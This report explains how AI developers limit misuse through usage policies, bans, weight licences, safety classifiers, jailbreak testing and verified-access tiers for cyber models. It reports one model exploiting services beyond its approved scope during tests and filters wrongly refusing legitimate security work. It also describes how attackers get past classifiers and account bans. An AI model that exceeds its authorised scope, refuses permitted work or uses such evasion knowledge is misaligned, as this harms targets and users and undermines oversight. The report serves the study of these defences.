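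When customers use a model through a cloud provider, the developer may be unable to see who they are or what they request. Anthropic applies its usage policy to customers who reach Claude through cloud companies and authorised resellers. Under its March 2024 terms for Google's cloud, however, Anthropic (2024) received data such as the volume of a customer's use, but no content. An older copy of the terms for Amazon's cloud shows that Anthropic also received notices when someone submitted harmful content there. Under those terms, Anthropic had to rely on Amazon to recognise a request for malware. On Google's cloud, it could learn little from a sudden rise in volume, which could equally mean that the customer's product had become popular. Both arrangements may have changed since.

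Zero data retention, which some business customers negotiate for confidentiality, is another obstacle. With it, the developer does not keep requests and answers after processing them. An automatic filter can still block a request as it arrives, but if a security company reports an attack a month later, the developer can no longer look up the attacker's conversations.

Some resellers have no permission from the developer. Anthropic's policy forbids people to "resell, proxy, or otherwise provide access to Claude through unauthorized means", which includes passing many people's requests through ordinary consumer subscriptions. It also forbids customers to give access to anyone Anthropic has banned. Proxy services weaken account bans in particular. If 50 people share an account through a proxy and the developer closes the account, the proxy's operator can open another, and the person who caused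 the ban may notice only a short interruption.

With GPT-3, OpenAI tried to deal with this problem by reviewing deployers' applications before they went live. According to the changelog in its usage policies, the company stopped making deployers wait for approval in October 2022. On 9 November, three weeks before it launched ChatGPT, it stopped requiring them to register applications at all. It would instead look for violations with "a combination of automated and manual methods".

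Reviewing every application would have been very hard at the scale the business then reached, but without that review OpenAI could no longer ask who a deployer's users were before something went wrong. The policy of November 2026 restores part of the old review requirement. A company now needs OpenAI's approval before it gives third parties direct access to OpenAI's models, but an application that merely uses a model for some of its features does not need review. The requirement covers the cases where OpenAI can see least, and a few intermediaries are much easier to vet than all the products built on an API, though the review won't cover a proxy that never applies.

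### How enforcement works in practice

Developers have disclosed little about enforcement. Klyman reports that in 2023 only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies, and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them. OpenAI now lets users appeal its decisions, and since February 2024 it has published case studies of the people it bans.

In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI reported that by October 2025 it had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its rules. That is about two a month. The networks included scammers, hackers and covert influence operations. OpenAI judged that they used AI to speed up familiar methods and gained no new offensive abilities from its models.

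The cases show that investigators often depend on evidence from outside the developer's servers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian network that used ChatGPT for investment, romance and gambling scams and to impersonate police. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp, where the scammers' messages could reach victims. A messaging company can learn from its users' complaints that an account is fraudulent, while the developer may have seen only a series of requests for friendly messages.

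Outside evidence also helps establish who is behind an account. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) case study on Russian-speaking malware developers describes accounts that sought help with password-stealing programs and a remote-access trojan, which lets an attacker control someone else's computer. OpenAI linked the accounts to criminal groups because the accounts' operators had posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel for such groups. In a companion case, OpenAI found that the activity of Korean-language accounts overlapped with attacks on South Korean diplomatic missions that the security company Trellix had described. These links explain OpenAI's attributions, but not necessarily how it first noticed the accounts.

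Users sometimes reveal harmful activity in what they tell a model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user who told ChatGPT about an influence operation's tactics. Investigators then found online activity that matched some of those tactics and targeted critics of China around the world.

OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) covers another influence operation, which used invented American and Chinese immigrant personas. Its operators had ChatGPT polish their work reports, which showed how they tried to avoid detection. They also asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several social media platforms. The group therefore used one model for both propaganda and the software to distribute it, and a developer that monitored only one of these uses could have missed the other.

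An operation can continue after a developer closes its accounts. In its October 2025 report, OpenAI describes the return of an influence operation, probably from Russia, that it had already acted against. The operators were using ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) confirms that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work, so a ban may deprive them of only one of several tools.

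All these cases involve people who used ChatGPT, where OpenAI deals with the user directly. They are good evidence that a developer can enforce rules on its own product, but almost none about rules passed on by contract through a deployer. They don't show how often OpenAI asks deployers to remove a user, how often deployers comply, or how many have lost access for not complying. Disputes won't provide much evidence either, because the standard contracts of both OpenAI and Anthropic send them to arbitration, which is usually private.

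A detection rate also cannot be calculated from the 40 networks, because nobody knows how many others went unnoticed. A rising number of bans could mean that OpenAI is catching a larger share of abusers or that there are more of them. Figures on how long banned accounts had been active would be more useful, because they would show how much an abuser can do before being banned.

### Licences for downloadable weights

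A developer that publishes a model's weights can attach a licence that lets people copy and use them on certain conditions. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences date from long before large language models and are common for ordinary software. They require little more than keeping the copyright and licence notices, though Apache also requires people to mark the files they change. Neither restricts what people may use the software for. DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence, so using R1 to commit fraud does not breach the licence, though it may be illegal.

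Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) include a list of prohibited uses, and anyone who passes on the model or a modified version must impose the same restrictions on the next person. Meta's Llama licence similarly incorporates an acceptable use policy, and anyone who redistributes the model must include a copy of the licence. On paper, these licences, like the API contracts, extend the developer's rules to people it has never dealt with.

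Of the 30 developers with use restrictions in Klyman's study, 12 had published the weights of their main models. Klyman considers the difficulty of enforcing such policies a major limitation, especially for these 12. As of 2024, no one had legally tested whether a developer could enforce the use restrictions in a RAIL licence, and hardly anyone was employed to try to enforce them.

A developer would hesitate to enforce its licence because breaches are hard to detect and prove. For example, if someone runs Llama on a private computer to write posts for accounts that pose as voters, Meta cannot see it. Even if a social media platform discovers the accounts and suspects Llama, Meta still needs the operator's name, evidence that its model wrote the posts and a court with jurisdiction over the operator, who may live abroad.

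Meta also needs a legal basis for its claim. A contract binds only the people who agreed to it, and this operator may have received the file from a friend without agreeing to anything. Copyright could bind the operator without an agreement, but the law is unsettled on whether it protects weights, because a training program produces the numbers rather than a human author. Even if Meta won, it could not be sure the operator had deleted every copy. The lawsuit would cost Meta far more than it could hope to recover.

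Licence conditions are easier to enforce against companies, which have an address and assets and cannot easily offer a hosting service in secret. The licence for Falcon 180B prohibited users from hosting the model through an API, and Alibaba's licence for Qwen-VL restricted its use by companies with more than 100 million users. Both conditions look commercial, but a developer could use similar ones for safety by permitting only hosts that keep filters and account rules in place. This would not affect people who run the model themselves, but it would cover many users of a model too large for most people's hardware.

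### How restrictions disappear when people modify a model

A use restriction reaches later users only if everyone who passes the model on also passes on the restriction. Suppose a developer publishes a model under terms that ban its use for disinformation. Someone fine-tunes it to write advertising, uploads the result and labels it "Apache 2.0", out of carelessness or because the label attracts more users. Someone else merges this version with another model. A software company then builds the merged model into a product, checks the label and finds no restriction on use.

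The modifier had no right to change the terms, and a court might decide that the ban still applies. In practice the ban no longer influences anyone's behaviour, because the company at the end of the chain has never seen it. Unlike a deliberate misuser, this company would have obeyed the rule, but the developer lost its influence over the company through an error two steps earlier.

Distillation removes restrictions more thoroughly, since the new model contains none of the original model's file. A licence or contract can only forbid it. OpenAI's new policy bans it partly for safety reasons, because training on a model's outputs can "transfer capabilities without carrying those safeguards over". The ban also covers people who prepare training data or score answers for a substitute model, even if someone else does the training, so a supplier who does such work now risks losing its OpenAI account.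 OpenAI has much less power over a company in another country that already has the data.

### What a repository can remove

Most people download open-weight models from a repository such as Hugging Face, which distributes files that its users upload. The repository has its own terms and can remove a file or close an uploader's account without going to court. It can also make people log in and accept conditions before downloading. These powers restore some of the control that a developer gives up when it publishes weights, though the repository's staff decide how to use them.

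A use-restricted licence can help a developer get a modified model taken down. If someone removes the refusals from Llama and advertises the result for phishing, Meta can tell the repository hosting it that the upload violates Llama's licence. If Llama had been released under the MIT licence, Meta would have no such complaint, and the repository would have to rely on its own rules. A licence that is almost useless against a private user may therefore still be worth having, because it gives repositories a reason to act.

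Repository moderators can see a model's file and description but not how people use the model after downloading it. If someone uploads an altered model and describes it as a writing assistant, moderators have little reason to test it. They also have reasons to tolerate models that do not refuse requests, since people use them for fiction and safety research. Researchers have counted thousands of altered text models, which suggests that moderators usually leave them up.

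When a repository removes a model, people who have downloaded it can upload their copies elsewhere. Removal mainly affects people who would have found the model through a search and wouldn't know where else to look. It therefore offers some protection against misuse by beginners, who may also be unable to remove a model's refusals themselves.

### Whom the rules bind

Klyman makes a reasonable case that use restrictions are worth having even if nobody enforces them. Most companies and individuals are not trying to do harm, and many will follow a clear rule because it exists. For example, a company's lawyers may read the policy and block a doubtful product, a decision that would not appear in any threat report.

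Terms of use also bind people whose work makes models safer. Klyman cites research finding that none of seven major developers gave researchers a comprehensive exemption from their policies, and more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for legal protection. OpenAI's current list of prohibited uses still includes "unsolicited safety testing". Such a rule is more likely to deter a university researcher, who may give up a project to avoid losing an account, than a criminal who was going to break the rules anyway. Developers could avoid much of this problem by exempting researchers who report what they find.

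Klyman points out that stricter enforcement may require developers to monitor users closely, at some risk to their privacy, or lead models to refuse more harmless requests. The cloud terms that kept customers' content from Anthropic made abuse harder to find, but they also protected the confidential work of companies that had done nothing wrong.

Contracts are likely to work on third parties that are identifiable and have something to lose. A software company whose product depends on Claude will probably remove an abusive client when Anthropic asks, because it would otherwise lose the product. A cloud provider has a similar interest in keeping its agreement with the developer. The state-backed group that used Claude for espionage had no such interest, and the usage policy mattered only because it entitled Anthropic to close the group's accounts after finding them.

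## Filters and monitoring on hosted models

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can check each request and answer and block those that break its rules, whatever the customer agreed to. Because these checks don't rely on users keeping their promises, they are the main safety limit available against people who would ignore a contract.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a company sells a programming assistant built on a hosted model, and a user asks it to find a weakness in a bank's login server and write a program that exploits it. Developers arrange their checks differently and publish few details, but this is roughly what can happen to the request.

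The company's software adds its own instructions and sends everything to the developer, where an input classifier scores the text for signs of a forbidden purpose. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trains such classifiers. Researchers write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, but helping someone acquire restricted chemicals is forbidden. A language model then writes many examples of each kind, and the classifier learns to tell them apart. When a new danger appears, the researchers can change the list and generate new examples.

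Running a large classifier on every request takes a lot of compute, so some developers use two stages. The first stage uses little compute to screen every request and passes suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate classifier. OpenAI's first stage checks only whether the conversation touches on a dangerous topic, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's newest first stage is a probe, a small calculation on the numbers that the model produces internally. The probe adds almost no compute because the model has to produce those numbers anyway.

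If the request passes the input check, the model may still refuse it because of its training. A developer can also make refusals depend on who is asking. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts that the company considers higher risk, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

If the model starts to answer, an output classifier checks the text as it appears. Anthropic's 2025 version scored the answer after every token and stopped it once the score passed a threshold, so a user might see the first lines of a forbidden answer but not the rest. The 2026 version scores the answer together with the request, since some harmful answers look harmless on their own.

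A developer can refuse a suspicious request or reroute it to a weaker model that can help with ordinary programming but probably couldn't write a working exploit. If the request was legitimate, rerouting gives the user a worse answer instead of none.

In the remaining steps, the developer adds up the warnings an account has collected over many requests. OpenAI may limit access to the model during a review if suspicious cyber activity passes certain thresholds, according to its *Cybersecurity checks*. Human reviewers can read the flagged conversations, and the developer then restores access or suspends the account.

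In this example the account belongs to the company that sells the assistant, so suspending it would cut off every user. OpenAI addresses this with the safety identifier, a label for an individual end user that the deployer sends with that person's requests. OpenAI's *Safety checks* says the company may block an identifier linked to suspicious biological or chemical activity. It also warns that the deployer's whole organisation can lose access after repeated violations, so deployers have a good reason to label their users.

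A deployer can change its own instructions, add or remove its own filters, and decide whether to identify its users, but it cannot change the developer's classifiers, the model's refusal training, or how the developer scores accounts and decides to suspend them. The developer may apply different checks in different products. OpenAI notes that its cyber safeguards for the API differ from those in Codex, its programming tool.

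### How well Anthropic's classifiers work

Sharma and colleagues tested two systems, and neither achieved all the results the paper reports. The first was a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets a model to answer most forbidden questions in a field. About 183 people took part actively, and they spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. No submission got the prototype to answer all ten with even half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have used it in a product.

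The second system, which covered only chemical weapons, was practical enough to use. It cut the success rate of attacks from 86%, with refusal training alone, to less than 5%. It refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary conversations, or about 19 in the sample of 5,000, and increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%. The attacks in this test were automated, so nobody had the chance to study the system and adapt.

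The researchers also measured each layer's contribution on a random sample of people's attempts against the prototype. The attempts succeeded 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% against one with refusal training. Adding an input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding an output classifier too reduced it to 0.5%. The first figure is low probably because the testers had reworded their questions so heavily that even an unguarded model gave few useful answers. Refusal training made little difference against these testers, but the classifiers stopped most of the attempts that got past it. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the refusal training stays in place, but the developer no longer controls whether the classifiers are used.

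Cunningham and colleagues compared four later systems, again using questions about weapons of mass destruction. They counted a flaw as serious if one attack got a system to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half as much detail as an unguarded model would give.

| System | Attempts by testers | Serious flaws | Flaws per 100,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (first system = 100) |
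|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest improvement is the lower cost. If the first system added about 24% to the cost of running the model, as the 2025 system did, the last adds less than 1%, which a developer can hardly call too expensive.

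The gain in security is less certain. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last system without finding a universal jailbreak. But if they had found serious flaws at the same rate as in the first system, they would have expected only about four in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The reward scheme and some of the questions also changed between tests. Experts working outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the version of the two-stage system that had no probe, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

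The drop in wrongful refusals is also smaller than it appears. The researchers compare the last system's rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%. The last system refused slightly more ordinary traffic than the two before it.

An attacker who gets past a classifier may end up with a much weaker model than the one Anthropic sells. One evasion method reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another reduced it to 49%. But the difference between the two scores suggests that attackers could find methods that weaken the model less.

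### How long experts need to defeat the safeguards

AISI measures safeguards by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. It tested two leading models, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, on requests about biological misuse. The experts broke the first model's safeguards in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness, but needed more than seven hours and a new method for the second. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

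That is a large improvement, but it compares only two models in one of the best-defended areas. AISI found that safeguards outside biology were often much easier to defeat, and that some models answered certain harmful requests without a jailbreak. More capable models were not noticeably harder to attack. Across the models in one public competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI thinks robustness depends mainly on how much effort a developer puts into its defences.

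Cyber safeguards have improved too, but experts can still bypass them. AISI's testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. Hours of expert work may become a less useful measure of safeguards, because in February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

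OpenAI has since put more work into refusal training. In its own tests of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. The gap probably overstates the progress. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that attacker models generated the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly.

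A 91.5% refusal rate also offers limited protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, but persistence does help attackers. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. OpenAI's jailbreak tests in the system card leave out the classifiers it uses in its products. Those classifiers should stop some of the answers that the model fails to refuse.

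### Why most blocked requests are innocent

Even a very accurate filter blocks mostly legitimate requests if malicious ones are rare. Suppose a developer receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its filter catches 99% of the malicious requests and blocks 0.4% of the legitimate ones, which is close to the increase in refusals caused by Anthropic's 2025 system. Each day, the filter would block 99 malicious requests and about 40,000 legitimate ones.

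The filter will block 99 malicious requests and about 40,000 legitimate ones, so only about 1 in 400 blocked requests is malicious. If each takes two minutes to review, the developer needs about 170 human reviewers working eight-hour days to check them all. Catching the last malicious request would barely change these numbers, but reducing wrongful blocks to 0.05% of legitimate requests would bring them down to about 5,000. About 1 in 50 blocked requests would then be malicious, and 21 reviewers could check them all.

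Scoring accounts helps much more. Suppose the 10 million requests come from a million users who make ten each, and ten of these users make all the malicious requests. The developer reviews only accounts with at least three blocked requests in a day. This will almost certainly include all ten attackers, but only about eight innocent users if wrongful blocks fall at random. More than half of the accounts under review will then belong to attackers.

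Wrongful blocks fall more heavily on people who defend computer networks, because they ask for many of the same things as attackers and may even use identical wording. A tester whom a company has hired to break into its network may need a working exploit to prove that a weakness is real. A software maker may have to reproduce an attack before it can fix the flaw.

Suppose 1% of the million users work in security and receive half of the 40,000 wrongful blocks. On average, two of each security worker's ten requests will be blocked. If each request has the same one-in-five chance, about 3,200 security workers will have at least three blocked requests in a day. Most accounts under review will then belong to security workers and only about 1 in 320 to an attacker, which is little better than reviewing every blocked request.

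Filters for biological and chemical weapons disrupt less legitimate use because few people have a good reason to ask how to produce a nerve agent in quantity. AISI similarly thinks that misuse may be easier to defend against when it has fewer legitimate counterparts. But Sharma and colleagues found that their chemical-weapons classifiers increased wrongful refusals more noticeably for chemistry questions. The average rate of wrongful refusals across all traffic can therefore be low even when a small profession finds the model frustrating to use.

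OpenAI warned of this problem before releasing Astra. It said the safeguards would initially cause more friction than it ultimately intended and might slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security and tasks with no obvious connection to it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) claims that Astra avoids unnecessary refusals better than its predecessor, but OpenAI measured this without Astra's system-level safeguards, so the result doesn't count requests that a classifier blocks.

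A developer can reduce wrongful blocks by raising the score at which its filter intervenes, but then more attacks get through. The developer can also relax the filter only for defenders whose identity it has verified.

### What the filters miss

A harmful project can consist largely of harmless requests. Someone preparing an attack may need explanations of how a network works, help with a faulty script and a summary of technical documents. Thousands of honest users ask for the same things every day, and blocking all such requests would ruin the product. The developer therefore has to recognise a harmful project from the combination of requests.

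OpenAI has extended its monitoring of high-risk users to cover more context, and it now tries to combine warning signs from separate conversations through a safeguard it calls "safety context". This should help when one person does all the work through one account, but much less when someone spreads the requests over several accounts or several companies' models.

Combining requests also requires records, which the developer doesn't have for customers with zero data retention. If the agreement allows it, the developer could keep only the filter's scores. A reviewer would then know that an account had triggered 12 warnings, but not whether the customer was breaking into a hospital or testing its defences.

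The classifier tests described above don't cover disinformation. It is often impossible to tell from the text alone who is behind it, so monitoring accounts is probably more useful than filtering.

Developers don't claim that their defences are complete. Cunningham and colleagues, who all work at Anthropic, write that "no defenses are perfectly robust" and that attackers typically develop new methods. A filter can still be worth having even if it doesn't stop every attack.

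The usual reply is that several imperfect layers can still make misuse slow, expensive and risky. An attacker has to get past all of them, and each failed attempt may add to the evidence against the account. Long technical tasks give the defender a further advantage. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, a figure based on their most successful tester. If a task has ten steps and partial answers are useless, the attacker gets all ten only 0.6% of the time. The model underestimates real attackers, who can try again or find a missing step elsewhere, but it explains why a filter that often fails on single questions may still prevent a complicated project.

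*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research non-profit FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker with FAR.AI's tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for each of four leading models. FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on all four. It found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one would cost more than $14,000. Breaking xAI's Grok 4.5 or Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 each, and breaking Grok's cyber safeguards cost $24. FAR.AI cautions that its results don't show that any model is secure, because it didn't try every attack and skilled people would probably find more.

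These figures only partly support the reply about layers. A cost of $14,000 would put off most amateurs, but not a state-backed group or a successful ransomware gang, and amateurs can switch to a model whose safeguards can be broken for $24. AISI argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models are still worthwhile because they give defenders time to prepare, though they don't do so for attacks where Grok or Gemini is already good enough.

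## Access for verified users

A filter that scores only the text of a request cannot distinguish a hospital's security tester from an intruder who sends the same request. To treat them differently, the developer has to know who is asking. Trusted access schemes give verified users capabilities that the developer refuses to everyone else.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a user who wants to check a repair for a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites, using a program that exploits the flaw. GPT-5.5 refused to write the program for an ordinary account and suggested safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. For a verified account, the same model wrote the program but refused to try it on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version for a smaller group of users, also tried it on a live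 website.

Verification also makes it easier to find attackers among the people whose requests a filter blocks. In the earlier hypothetical example, the filter sent about 3,200 security workers and ten attackers to review each day. If nine in ten of those workers had verified accounts that no longer triggered the filter, about one reviewed account in 33 would belong to an attacker, instead of one in 320.

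An identity check does not establish whether a user is authorized to attack a particular network. A verified tester could try to break into a former employer's systems, and the React request included no proof of who owned the website. OpenAI therefore combines identity checks with legal attestations, restrictions on use and monitoring, according to its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

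### What applicants have to prove

OpenAI announced in December 2025 that it was planning a trusted access programme, and warned that its next models might help attackers break into well-defended systems. ABP Live's *OpenAI Says Its Next AI Models Could Create ‘High’ Cyber Threats* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on a set of hacking exercises in August 2025, and its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November.

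OpenAI began piloting Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), security teams that needed more permissive models could express interest in a separate, invitation-only programme. By April, individuals could verify their identity on a web page and companies could apply through an OpenAI representative, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this approach as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses them.

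The scheme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's range of cybersecurity products, and individuals must meet stricter requirements to join. As of November 2026, they must be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and protect their account with a physical security key. Existing users had until 1 October to comply. Meeting all the requirements does not guarantee approval.

The security key is meant to stop criminals from taking over verified users' accounts. It holds a secret that nobody can copy to another device. When the user signs in, OpenAI's server sends a new challenge, the key signs it, and the server verifies the signature. A criminal who tricks the user into revealing a password can't produce that signature without the key. The key does not stop a verified user from lending it to someone or typing in another person's requests.

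Organisations go through a separate review, in which OpenAI may ask about their security work and how they want to use the models. An administrator then chooses which employees or internal projects get access. Daybreak is off by default, so the standard safeguards still apply to an approved employee's ordinary requests.

OpenAI also forbids approved customers to share their access. They may not resell it or build it into a product for outside users, and a company that serves the public has to keep Daybreak in separate internal projects. A security firm can test a client's network with explicit permission, but it can't give the client access to Daybreak. Customers can use Daybreak through Amazon's cloud, but OpenAI still has to approve them first, so it keeps control over who gets access. A developer can easily lose that control when a cloud provider resells its model.

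Verified access suits security work because the owner of a network can give a tester permission, which the tester can show to others. Persuasion has no equivalent, since a developer could verify that someone works for a political campaign but not that the campaign will publish its messages under its own name.

### What each tier unlocks

OpenAI can loosen the filters around a model for verified users' accounts without changing the model. Trained refusals are part of the model's weights, so to loosen those, OpenAI has to train another version of the model and control who may use it.

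The first such version was GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI released to its highest tiers of verified users in April. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), it refuses legitimate security work less often than GPT-5.4 and can analyse compiled software without the source code. GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May, at first only for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI trained it mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every security test.

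In August OpenAI introduced two access tiers. Daybreak Blue removed the filters from GPT-5.6 Sol, and Daybreak Red gave access to GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI compared the models on advanced requests, such as exploit chains, which combine several flaws in one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with its filters on and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%.

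Blue access made almost no difference for these requests, because the model had been trained to refuse them and did so nearly every time, even without the filters. It is more useful for work that the model does not refuse but a filter may interrupt, such as analysing malware or checking a repair.

The table shows the main options at the end of November 2026. Individuals cannot apply for Red access, though some have it as an exception.

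| Access | Who can get it | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any customer | General models with standard safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals from GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and some other general models |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Fewer refusals from GPT-6 Astra and other general models; use of GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| Daybreak Red with a further approval | Organisations that OpenAI approves for this model | Use of GPT-6 Cyber |

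In April OpenAI warned that customers with zero data retention might face limits on its most permissive models, especially if they used them through another company's platform. Daybreak approval does not include zero data retention. Customers that have it and want to use GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's strongest hacking model, must also set up what OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing and send their requests from an approved internet address.

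### From a risk threshold to a restricted release

OpenAI decides how tightly to restrict a model partly by rating how dangerous its abilities are. Its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy, ties safety precautions to thresholds called High and Critical. OpenAI rated GPT-5.4 High for cybersecurity and considered its safeguards good enough for a broad release, with fewer refusals for verified users.

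GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Fried, 2026) reports that, according to a company vice president, Astra can find previously unknown flaws and devise attacks on a wide range of well-defended systems without step-by-step human direction. During testing, it found two such flaws and combined them in one attack.

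In September 2026, OpenAI released Astra to ordinary customers with safeguards against advanced hacking and gave a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber abilities. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, reports that the testers protect critical infrastructure and include the US government and companies in the trusted access scheme. OpenAI declined to name the organisations. It planned to extend this access to Daybreak Blue once it was confident in the safeguards, but at the end of November Blue users still got the standard version of Astra unless their organisation also had Red approval.

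OpenAI decides who gets a model based on how rarely it refuses requests as well as on its risk rating. It rated GPT-5.6-Cyber High rather than Critical, but still restricted it to Red customers because it refuses so little. A moderately capable model that complies can be more useful to an attacker than a stronger one that refuses. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released to selected Red customers in November, is rated Critical and also rarely refuses. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks in one hacking test, while Astra with Blue access refused all of them.

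Checking users does not help if the model goes beyond what they asked for. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6-Cyber exploited services outside the approved scope in about one in 18 attempts, compared with about one in 1,400 for GPT-6 Cyber. An honest tester using the older model could have accidentally attacked someone else's system. If the models behave the same way in real work, this improvement matters as much as the identity check.

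### Anthropic's smaller circle

Anthropic started with a much smaller group, offering Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 only to organisations it had selected for Project Glasswing. It wanted to give defenders a head start. An AFP report in The Standard puts the number of organisations at 40, while Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* (2026) puts it at about 50. *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access worldwide, adds India and 14 other countries* (Arora, 2026) names Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase among them.

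A week later OpenAI wrote, without naming Anthropic, that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted to admit as many legitimate defenders as possible, using automated checks and objective criteria. A regional hospital has a good claim to such access because it has to protect its own network, and its attackers can use other models whether or not Anthropic has selected the hospital.

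But a small group can protect many people who are not in it. If Microsoft finds and repairs a flaw in Windows, every customer who installs the update benefits. Anthropic said that the Glasswing organisations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, and that finding flaws was becoming less of a bottleneck than verifying them, developing repairs and getting people to install the repairs. Letting thousands more people search for flaws would barely speed up those steps, though it would help organisations that write their own software.

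A small group is also less likely to contain someone who misuses the model. Suppose each approved organisation has a one-in-1,000 chance of misusing its access or letting an outsider in. The chance that at least one does so is about 5% with 50 organisations, 18% with 200, and over 99% with 5,000. A developer that admits thousands of users therefore has to assume some will misuse the model, and it needs to be able to find them quickly. If a single incident could do enormous harm, it makes sense to start with a small group.

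The head start is temporary. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards. In June it added about 150 organisations to Glasswing. It planned to offer similar models to all customers once it had developed strong enough safeguards.

Meanwhile, OpenAI became more selective. About three weeks after objecting to central decisions about access, it limited GPT-5.5-Cyber to defenders of critical infrastructure. In September it chose Astra's testers itself, and in November it required a further approval for GPT-6 Cyber. Its objection is still a convincing argument against keeping the group of users permanently small, but OpenAI has evidently accepted that a developer may have to choose the first users of a dangerous model.

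### Deciding access by published rules

Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, argue that developers make decisions about model access in an ad hoc and opaque way. They propose that each company publish a "Responsible Access Policy" built around an access assessment matrix. One side of the matrix lists ways of using a model, such as chatting with it, fine-tuning it or downloading its weights, and the other lists groups of users, such as the public, researchers and governments.

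The developer would assess the benefits and risks of each combination of user group and type of access. For example, it might offer the public a chat service, let trusted researchers fine-tune the model, and give the weights only to a government safety institute. It would commit in advance to conditions for granting or withdrawing each type of access. If the evidence was unclear, it could first let a group use the model through a closely monitored API and study what happened. Kembery and Reed advise particular caution with downloadable weights.

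In 2024 they criticised OpenAI's Preparedness Framework for mentioning trusted parties without criteria for who counts as one. OpenAI has since published tables of which Daybreak tier unlocks which model that look a lot like part of the matrix. Its requirements for individuals' accounts are also precise. But the final decision depends on broad factors, including an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". A large security company can easily claim that ability, while a small water utility may only want to protect itself.

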